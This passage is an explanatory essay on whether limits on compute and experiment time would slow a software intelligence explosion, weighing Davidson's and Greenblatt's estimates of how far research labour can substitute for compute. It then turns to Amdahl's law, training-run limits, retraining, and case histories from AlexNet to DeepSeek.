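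The comparison with factories may overstate how easily a laboratory could replace experiments with thinking. Firms that changed their methods over decades could also buy new machines, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not do. The laboratory would also have to find out which new research methods work, and that may itself take experiments. Davidson gives an extreme example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of how thinking could in principle replace experiments altogether. With unlimited thinking, AI systems could simulate a training run by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. Davidson does not consider this feasible. AI systems also run on chips, and simulating the run this way would take far more of them than the real experiment would.

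His objection about how much compute experiments need is harder to dismiss. Researchers need compute because they need experimental results. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with labour. In the CES formula, ten times the labour and ten times the experiments give ten times the effort, whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears.

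A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the frontier are informative, such as those that use 1 per cent as much compute as the largest training run. Better software makes these experiments more capable but doesn't reduce the share of frontier compute they need, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them. Davidson thinks the historical record counts against this answer. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

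But the number of experiments each company can run may matter more than the world's total. Suppose a company's spending on a model rises from $1 million to $100 million, and it always spends half as much on experiments as on the model. With either budget, it can run 500 experiments that each cost a thousandth as much as the model. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI also suggest that it had enough compute for plenty of near-frontier experiments. Final training runs took less than a tenth of its spending on research compute, so the rest could have paid for more than 900 experiments, each costing 1 per cent as much as all those runs together. Not all of it went on experiments of that size, but the leading laboratories could evidently afford many of them. The steady pace of software progress is therefore compatible with the sceptic's view.

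Davidson bases his range for ρ mostly on a judgement about the ceiling. He asks what an unlimited supply of superb researchers could do with today's chips. They could learn from smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make every piece of software run faster and come up with much better ideas. From this, and from talking to AI researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which rules out most values of ρ below −0.2. These improvements are realistic, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of learning from smaller experiments. But his estimate of their effect is a guess, and he says that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

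Finally, he doubts that AI research is limited by its weakest link. There may be several routes to much better AI, such as improving the tools around existing models or having models generate their own training data, and researchers need only one that takes little compute. Different research programmes may well be alternatives to each other, but within each one somebody still has to find out whether the result works.

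Davidson's conclusion is fairly cautious. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite any compute bottleneck, and defines such an explosion as effective compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no added hardware. He adds that the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference in the early stages. That is true for a tenfold increase in labour, but with a thousandfold increase, the pace at ρ = 0 is three times the pace at −0.2.

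### What AI's own history implies

Greenblatt made a different objection to the pessimistic values of ρ, based on the uneven growth of the two inputs. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, or a hundred million times. The number of people doing frontier research grew by three orders of magnitude, perhaps four. He thinks labour grew by only about two after adjusting for its quality and for the difficulty of dividing up the work. The ratio of compute to labour has already changed much more than it has in any factory, so if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become nearly useless by now.

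The formula supports his view. Suppose that compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, and that compute then grew by 8 orders of magnitude and labour by 3.5. At ρ = −0.4, a 1 per cent increase in compute today would speed up research by less than 0.02 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much a 1 per cent increase in that input would speed up research, so compute should take less than 2 per cent of the research budget. But AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on it. Compute's share would be 11 per cent at ρ = −0.2 and 26 per cent at −0.1, so values close to zero fit the history much better.

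If one instead assumes that the inputs matter equally now, the same calculation, run back to 2012, implies that extra researchers then would have achieved almost nothing. Greenblatt also finds this hard to believe.

He uses a thought experiment to show how much the result depends on the starting point. In it, the world has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than usual. An economist there who set both inputs to 1 and ρ to −0.4 would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could never make progress more than about six times as fast as Bob. Real laboratories are already much faster than that. Davidson replied that it is reasonable to assume the inputs are balanced today, because companies pay researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute, whereas nobody in Bob's world would bother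 to buy more chips.

Another answer is that the growth of the inputs has to be interpreted alongside their prices. Compute became vastly cheaper while wages rose, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher unless neither input could substitute for the other at all. This is correct, but it only partly defends a ρ of −0.4. When inputs are complements, companies buy more of the one that gets cheaper, but not enough to keep its share of their spending from falling. Compute's share of research budgets should therefore have shrunk, and Greenblatt thinks it plainly has not. An attempt to estimate ρ from laboratories' spending and input prices was inconclusive.

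Davidson conceded that Greenblatt's argument works against the simple model, and said it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if the second input is raw compute. He thought the model would survive if the second input were the number of near-frontier experiments. He guessed that this number has stayed roughly level or fallen a little, while effective research labour has grown perhaps tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold imbalance makes labour less useful than before, but a 1 per cent increase in labour still speeds up research by about 0.3 per cent. This version also explains why companies spend more and more on compute, since they need larger experiments just to stay near the frontier.

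Greenblatt counters by imagining a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that this company would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff think ten times faster and all match OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times faster, or more, since it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better thinking stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

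Davidson considered this the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one. The formula does not require the symmetry that Greenblatt appeals to. If the aliens amount to a tenfold cut in labour, then at ρ = −0.4 they are about four times slower than OpenAI, while tenfold more labour makes a company only 2.4 times faster. The coincidence is therefore smaller than it sounds, because the gains from extra labour tail off gradually. But the formula also implies that extra chips would be almost useless to the aliens if they were slow enough. This is doubtful, because they could leave computers to try out designs automatically, as evolution did without any thought.

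Greenblatt accepted that a different kind of model might still produce a low ceiling. In this model, more compute always helps, and labour multiplies its effect, but only up to a limit, perhaps because a laboratory has already designed its experiments as well as anyone could. Time could also be a limit if researchers have to run experiments one after another, however many chips they have.

### More researchers or cleverer ones

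All these estimates of ρ describe what happens when a field gets more researchers. Davidson considers this a major drawback, because in a software intelligence explosion the AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The CES formula has only one quantity for labour, so anyone who uses it for AI has to decide how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth. Even that may not be enough, because a brilliant researcher might reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the experiments, which would have the same effect as ten times the compute.

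Cunningham and colleagues try to convert gains in AI capability into an equivalent number of extra AI workers. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and a study of how much inference compute can make up for a smaller training run. Their figures imply that one extra point on the index is worth between 16 and 35 per cent more AI workers. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so each copy of it would be worth between about 11 and 120 copies of the older model. The wide range reflects how uncertain the conversion is. The underlying estimates are also out of date, and they come from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

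Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that each point on the index would have to increase research effort by 15 per cent for AI progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9 per cent a point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that the benefit per point is rising.

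Human history provides less evidence. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate how the ability of American researchers changed between 1960 and 2017. Lacking a direct measure, they inferred ability from earnings. People who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. As universities expanded, the share of the labour force doing research tripled, and more of these less able people became researchers. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent.

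If so, part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas getting harder to find happened because the average researcher had become less able. Allowing for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high in a broad class of models, which is the same as dividing β by 1.85. But Ekerdt and Wu correct the headcount by counting a researcher of twice the ability as two researchers, which assumes how much greater ability is worth.

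Their data also contain only a limited change in researchers' average ability, which halved rather than rose as the profession grew. The data include no period in which researchers became several times more able while their numbers and equipment stayed the same.

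## Serial dependence: experiments that must wait for one another

The CES formula includes the amount of research effort but not the order of the work. A laboratory may have to wait for the results of one experiment before it can design the next, and training runs take weeks or months. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work.

These limits have different remedies. Cleverer researchers may need fewer experiments in a row, and more chips can shorten a training run up to a point. Better coordination can reduce duplication. Most of the evidence on how much each limit matters comes from calculations and thought experiments rather than measurements.

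### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when they can speed up only part of it. The same rule applies to a research project. If a share *w* of the calendar time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest of the work goes *s* times faster, the speed-up for the whole project is:

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose researchers spend 30 days of a 100-day project waiting for experiments to finish and 70 days thinking, programming and studying results. Researchers who work ten times faster need 7 days for their part, so the project takes 37 days and goes 2.7 times faster. At a hundred times the speed, it takes 30.7 days. Even infinitely fast researchers would need 30 days, so no amount of intelligence could speed up the project more than 3.3 times.

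This ceiling holds only if the waiting time is fixed. Researchers who think better, not just faster, might need one experiment where others need three. That would cut the waiting to 10 days and raise the ceiling to 10.

The 30 per cent figure is invented, but Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives real ones. It puts a leading training run at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. If a developer could shorten everything except the final run to almost nothing, new models would arrive four to eight times as often. The true limit on this speed-up could be lower, because researchers also wait for smaller experiments, or higher, because they do other work while a model trains.

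### Why more chips don't simply shorten a training run

A model learns in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model so that it predicts that text better, and make the adjustment. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so it must wait for the current one to finish. Within a step, the text passes through the model's layers in order, since each layer works on the output of the one before. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) concludes that much larger training runs will depend on loosening these two dependencies, between batches and between layers.

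Extra chips can reduce the number of training steps by processing more text in each one (a larger batch). This works well up to the "critical batch size", beyond which a model needs more text in total to become equally good. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that this size is close to zero when training begins, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as training went on, they trained a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to a slightly better result than the original run, in 43 per cent fewer steps.

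Extra chips can also speed up each step by dividing the arithmetic more finely, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, simulated this for Nvidia's H100 chips and projected that eight times as many chips would shorten a small model's run by a factor of 2.7. The faster run would therefore use about three times as many chip-hours.

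Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers, each requiring four exchanges between chips per step. If an exchange takes at least 9 millionths of a second, a step takes at least 4.3 thousandths of a second. With batches of 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), the largest run that fits into three months is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no matter how many chips the developer has. Chips would start to lose efficiency in much smaller three-month runs, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

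Both figures are well above the estimated size of any run so far. By the same formula, a developer with unlimited chips could train a model using as much compute as Grok 4 in about half a day, though very inefficiently. Frontier runs last for months mainly because developers have limited chips and want the best model those chips can produce. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because by then the hardware and methods may be out of date.

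The minimum could rise if developers run out of new text and have to train on the same text repeatedly. Min found that small models trained this way did best with batches of around 64 text sequences, compared with 512 to 2,048 in public recipes for models of similar size. Smaller batches mean more steps. Extrapolating the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text gives 340 million steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. Min offers this only as an illustration, since the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model.

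Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, adds another delay. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that larger batches require more new attempts, which may take longer to collect.

### Faster researchers and more researchers

Suppose an investigation has 20 stages, each of which depends on the one before. A researcher who thinks ten times faster does the thinking for all 20 stages in a tenth of the time. Ten researchers of ordinary speed cannot divide the stages among themselves, because no stage can start until the previous one is finished. They can pursue ten different investigations instead, but some of these will overlap.

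Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the size of this difference. Its model holds compute fixed and gives research labour an exponent of 0.5, so researchers who think 30 times faster speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers achieves less because some of their work is duplicated. The model represents this duplication with a λ of 0.6, which lowers the exponent to 0.3 and the speed-up to about 2.8. On these assumptions, a laboratory would need about 290 times as many researchers to match the benefit of thinking 30 times faster.

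The exponents are rough guesses, and the model does not treat waiting separately. In the 100-day project, thinking 30 times faster would speed up the work only 3.1 times.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) gives a more detailed version of Greenblatt's comparison between OpenAI and a company of slow-thinking aliens. It compares three hypothetical companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of time and talent.

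| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a frontier AI company | Similar to a frontier AI company's after rapid hiring | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

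NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they fit 50 years of work into one. SlowCorp's staff think so slowly that a year feels to them like a week.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress. By the same symmetry as in the alien example, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

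Amdahl's law is one reason to doubt this symmetry. In the 100-day project, researchers who think 50 times more slowly take 3,530 days, or 35 times as long, while those who think 50 times faster take 31.4 days, which is only 3.2 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland deliberately leave this effect out, asking readers to ignore both AutomatedCorp's advantage in having decades for long training runs and SlowCorp's difficulty in fitting a run into a week. When a commenter objected that ten times the chips would not make a run ten times faster, the reply was to imagine that SlowCorp's chips were 50 times faster instead. The thought experiment is about how far thinking can replace compute, so it cannot show how much of a laboratory's time is spent on unavoidable waiting.

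Another commenter questioned the comparison because SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but uses methods from a world with far fewer. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of its testing. SlowCorp does badly partly because it has had no time to adapt, and AutomatedCorp, which has 50 years to adapt, has no matching advantage. The commenter thought the adapted company would still be slower than today's laboratories but could not guess by how much. This is a serious problem for the argument, which depends on readers having a reliable intuition about SlowCorp.

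Greenblatt and Lifland also allowed for the diminishing returns of adding people, cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold but increasing AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. One commenter worried that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. Even with a severe penalty for duplication, an exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, having 50 times as many would help about as much as working five times faster.

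### A limit on experiments per day

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson suggested how a model might represent a laboratory that can run only so many experiments a day:

progress per week = log(1000 + *L*^0.5 × *E*^0.5)

*L* is research labour and *E* is the number of experiments. Progress at first rises almost in proportion to the combined effort, *L*^0.5 × *E*^0.5, and then more and more slowly. Davidson meant the formula as a sketch. Taken literally, it gives some progress even when nobody does any research, but subtracting log 1000 corrects that.

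With this correction, the result depends heavily on how the combined effort of today's laboratories compares with the constant of 1,000. If their combined effort is also 1,000, progressing ten times faster requires about a thousand times the effort, which takes about a million times the labour when the number of experiments is fixed. If their combined effort is only 10, the same speedup takes about 110 times the labour.

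This is one of Davidson's reasons for doubting the formula. The constant would need a value at which going from Greenblatt's slow aliens to OpenAI's present staff helps a great deal, but going from there to superintelligence helps little. He also argues that the same formula would make it pointless to expand research in other sciences beyond a certain size, and that this has never happened. However, no other science has had its labour multiplied a thousandfold in a short time. Finally, he thinks the formula underestimates how much AI researchers could improve and speed up experiments.

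Davidson still expects this kind of limit to have some effect. Greenblatt's main argument is that compute has grown enormously without making labour useless. That is not evidence against the limit, because extra chips do not necessarily let a laboratory run more experiments in sequence.

### Retraining each new generation

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would keep finding better algorithms, but many would help only once someone had trained a new model with them. If every generation of models took three months to train, progress could not keep accelerating.

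Forethought argues that developers could avoid this by making each training run shorter. Its median estimate is that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training must then take half as long to keep up. A developer can halve the training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after about six doublings rather than five, which makes the acceleration about 20 per cent slower. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the developer needs two, so retraining matters most in forecasts of the fastest acceleration.

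A simple simulation gives longer delays than the 20 per cent estimate. In one typical case, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100. The delays are longer because the simulation assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, whereas the 20 per cent estimate assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up.

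Both estimates assume that training runs can keep getting shorter, and Forethought accepts that retraining could cause much longer delays if they can't. The simulation starts with a 100-day run of 10²⁹ FLOP, five times the size at which Epoch AI expected three-month runs to start losing efficiency. Shortening that run might require new ways to train with larger batches.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests several ways to avoid full retraining. AI systems could improve the prompts and tools around an existing model, give it a short period of extra training, or modify parts of it directly. Where a new model is necessary, developers could split the gains from better algorithms between shorter training runs and more capable models. A thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency could cut a two-month run to a third of its length, about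 20 days, and leave a tenfold improvement for making the model more capable.

When Forethought added retraining to its larger model, the results barely changed. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that retraining has little effect, because the adjustment also makes progress slow down more gradually in cases where it would have slowed anyway.

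### Waiting and the use of compute

Serial dependence can explain why AI progress was slow, but not, on its own, why it used so much compute. If twelve experiments each take a month and each depends on the result of the one before, they will take a year, whether each needs one chip or 100,000. If waiting had been the only obstacle, progress could have been slow while using little compute.

Developers in a hurry use a lot of compute to avoid waiting for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Suppose a laboratory has to make ten design choices, each with two options. Testing them one at a time takes 20 runs over ten rounds, while testing every combination at once takes 1,024 runs in a single round. Competing companies have good reason to pay for some of this extra speed, so part of their experiment compute may go to running tests in parallel that they could have run in sequence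 with fewer runs.

Compute also had to grow in stages. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that it is much less risky for developers to increase their investment tenfold at a time, deciding after each step whether to continue, than to increase it a thousandfold all at once. Each step takes longer to prepare than the last as companies move from renting a few chips to building large data centres. This helps explain why the increase took years, but not why larger training runs were worth paying for.

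Frontier training runs have become longer, even as developers have gained more chips. Developers used both the additional chips and the extra time to train with more compute. If time had been the main constraint on training, they would have used the additional chips to finish runs sooner.

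## Case histories: ideas that waited for hardware

Many of the methods behind today's AI were invented long before they succeeded. Their histories show when someone had the idea, when suitable hardware went on sale, and what was still missing in between. These histories can make an explanation plausible, but nobody can test it by rerunning them with cleverer researchers or earlier chips. They are also biased towards ideas that eventually worked, because few people write about methods that had enough hardware and still failed.

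### Convolutional networks and AlexNet

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training it requires working out how changing each connection would affect the output. Backpropagation does this by working backwards through the layers from the error in the output. Hooker (2020) says in *The Hardware Lottery* that it was invented in 1963 and had been reinvented twice by 1988. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so it needs far fewer parameters. Researchers had built such networks by 1982, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained one with backpropagation.

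By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques. But the field lost interest when the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and interest returned only after AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes few differences in design between AlexNet and LeCun's networks. The main difference was size, since a network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million.

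No chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network that large. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel, but neural networks mostly need huge numbers of multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics chips (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games, were good at this. Researchers began running neural networks on them in the mid-2000s, and in 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its GPUs much easier to program for work other than graphics.

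Researchers also lacked a large set of labeled images. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li set out to collect pictures of every kind of object. Her team calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label them, but finished in two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, appeared in 2009 with 14 million images.

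Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Each full run took five or six days, so he had time for about 65 in a row. According to Understanding AI, the GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. If they were 200 times faster, a single run on an ordinary processor would have taken about three years.

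Hardware and data therefore explain most of the 23 years between LeCun's first network and AlexNet, but not the last two or three. ImageNet and CUDA were both available by 2009, and a graduate student could afford the equipment. Older methods still won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011. A Swiss laboratory used GPUs to win four other image contests in 2011, but those contests used smaller collections of images, and most computer vision researchers took little notice.

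### The transformer

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. Each new summary depends on the one before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer therefore has to work out the summaries one by one during training, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available.

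Attention, a technique that lets a network refer directly to any earlier word, already existed, but nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a team mostly at Google, removed the recurrent part. The new design, the transformer, processes all the words of a training text at once instead of waiting to finish one before starting the next. But it uses extra computation to compare every word with every other, and a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons.

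The first transformer needed only ordinary hardware. It set a record in machine translation after as little as twelve hours of training on eight Nvidia P100 chips, which had come out the year before. A P100 can perform about 10¹³ operations a second, so the run took at most 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have done that many operations in about an hour.

The field lacked the idea and the work needed to make it succeed. In a note on who did what, the team credits one member with proposing the switch to attention and two others with building the first models. Two more spent "countless long days" on new software that greatly improved the results and sped up the research. The note does not include the number of designs they tried and abandoned, so it is hard to judge how much compute the experiments behind the discovery took.

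The transformer was also well suited to the chips that researchers already had. On a processor that does one thing at a time, removing the recurrent part would have brought little benefit. And it may not have been the only good way to use a GPU. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, simplified two recurrent designs, from 1997 and 2014, so that a computer could train them in parallel. In the simplified versions, the summary *h* changes with each word according to

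*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ depend only on the current word. Two of these updates in a row combine into a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,024 words in about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

The simplified networks rivalled transformers on a range of tasks, which suggests that researchers could have developed a good parallel design years before anyone published one. The simplified networks might not have done equally well in the largest training runs, however, since Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer's lead over an older recurrent network grew with training compute.

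### Human feedback and reasoning

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated in 2017 that a program could learn from people's judgements about which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Two years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2. The method became famous only in late 2022, with ChatGPT, which was based on a far larger model.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), attributes the delay to the order in which the methods have to come. The large reinforcement learning projects of the late 2010s tried to learn almost everything from rewards, and mostly failed outside simulated games. Once a language model had learned from text, a little reinforcement learning was enough to make it do a specific task.

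A modest improvement in the starting model can make a previously useless training method work. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and receives a reward for each correct answer. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of the 64 succeeds is 0.6 per cent, so the model almost never has anything to learn from. If it is right 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 96 per cent.

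The evidence on whether written reasoning and human feedback need large models is mixed. Google researchers reported in 2022 that asking models to write out their reasoning helped only once the models had around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Anthropic found in the same year that training on human feedback made its small models worse at other tasks and its large ones better. But OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Feedback can evidently make a small model much better at following instructions, even if it can't give the model abilities it lacks.

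Reasoning also took time to develop after large models existed. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and the Google result in early 2022, but OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024. Some of that delay probably came from the search for a working training method, which may have required many large experiments.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the closest example of a lab whose access to chips was restricted while its other inputs were not. From October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting all earlier research and experiments.

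V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's total. Much of the saving came from engineering. Each token passes through only a small part of the network, and the chips do much of the arithmetic with fewer digits. They also exchange data while calculating, which partly makes up for the slow connections between them.

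Research seems to have replaced some of the chips DeepSeek would have needed, but coming later also helped. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about sevenfold in that time. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek beat the general trend somewhat, but most of its saving in compute is what one would expect from any good laboratory at that date.

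DeepSeek may also have trained V3 on the outputs of other companies' models. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of a larger language model with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that the web pages it trained on included text generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not set out to collect such text. Nobody has published figures showing how much V3 gained from distillation.

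The case is clearer for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. In one experiment, DeepSeek took a version of V3 that had not yet been trained for conversation and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it examples of reasoning. The model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 16 to 71 per cent. Imitating o1 cannot directly explain that increase, although DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach was worth trying.

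DeepSeek then tried two ways of teaching a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, to reason. The model scored 47 per cent on the same test when it learned by trial and error, and 73 per cent when it was trained on solutions written by R1. A small model could thus reason quite well, but the method that took the least compute required someone to have built a large model first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

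### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI that general methods that can use ever more computation have always ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years programming their understanding of the game into computers, and were dismayed when the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. General methods also overtook those built on human knowledge in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

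Sutton also explains why researchers keep repeating the mistake. The available computation hardly changes during a single project, so building in human knowledge is often the best way to get a result. Over a longer period, computation grows enormously, and the built-in knowledge makes that growth harder to use.

Hooker argues that some ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. She calls this the hardware lottery. Neural networks did poorly for decades because they were badly suited to general-purpose processors, and much of the specialized AI hardware of the 1980s was built for logic programming. They later succeeded because of graphics processors, which companies had designed for video games.

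A better approach could be losing out in the same way today. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were an attempt to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips designed around transformers could leave text diffusion, another way of generating language, without efficient hardware.

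Sutton and Hooker agree that good ideas had to wait for hardware, but they disagree about how much cleverness could have helped. Sutton thinks growing computation favours methods that are better in the long run, and that effort spent on anything else is largely wasted. Hooker thinks researchers could gain a lot by finding ideas that suit existing machines, or by getting someone to build machines that suit neglected ideas. The simplified recurrent networks fit both accounts. They were losing for a reason that had little to do with their merits, as Hooker would expect, but they became competitive only when Feng and colleagues changed them to use parallel hardware.

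Intelligence also matters more in Sutton's lesson than people usually think, because search and learning are themselves ideas, and researchers had to work out how to apply them on a large scale.

### Whether compute was the obstacle

Branwen makes the strongest claim for hardware in an essay draft, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on the supercomputers of earlier decades. But finding those techniques would have required running many failed versions on the same supercomputers, and nobody would have paid for that. Progress had to wait until hardware was cheap enough for people with almost no funding to fail repeatedly.

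One of Branwen's examples is the residual network, which adds shortcuts between layers so that very deep networks can learn. It transformed the field in 2015, yet someone had published the idea in 1988. It worked then, but on too small a scale to be of practical use. Branwen adds that papers tend to hide the role of trial and error by presenting each discovery as the result of insight.

On this account, good ideas were plentiful and nobody could tell which were right. But Branwen thinks this is because people are not clever enough to do without trial and error, and Yudkowsky explains the heavy use of compute the same way.

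Many people who worked in the field don't remember waiting for hardware. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that around 2011 progress seemed limited mainly by algorithms. He writes that he would not have been sure what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper changed his mind by showing that simply making a model larger improved it at many practical tasks.

In the discussion of the 2023 review of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, a reader who defended Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that effort and thinking time, not compute, held back AI for most of the past fifteen years. According to this reader, researchers spent more time deciding what to try, writing the code and analysing the results than waiting for training runs. The reader also thinks the researchers of 2008 would have needed many years to reach GPT-3 even with today's computers.

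Titan, the fastest supercomputer when AlexNet appeared, could perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, it could have completed a training run of GPT-3's size in about six and a half months, eight years before GPT-3. A real run would have been less efficient, and Branwen could object that nobody would have lent Titan to a field with so little to show. But in that case the obstacle was a lack of convincing results, which better ideas might have produced.

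When LeCun's 1989 network is rebuilt with modern techniques and trained on the same number of images, it makes about 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Those techniques would have lengthened the original training from three days to about twelve, which would still have been practical for LeCun. Reducing mistakes much further, however, would have taken a larger network and a faster computer, and some later inventions help only in networks far too big for the computers of 1989.

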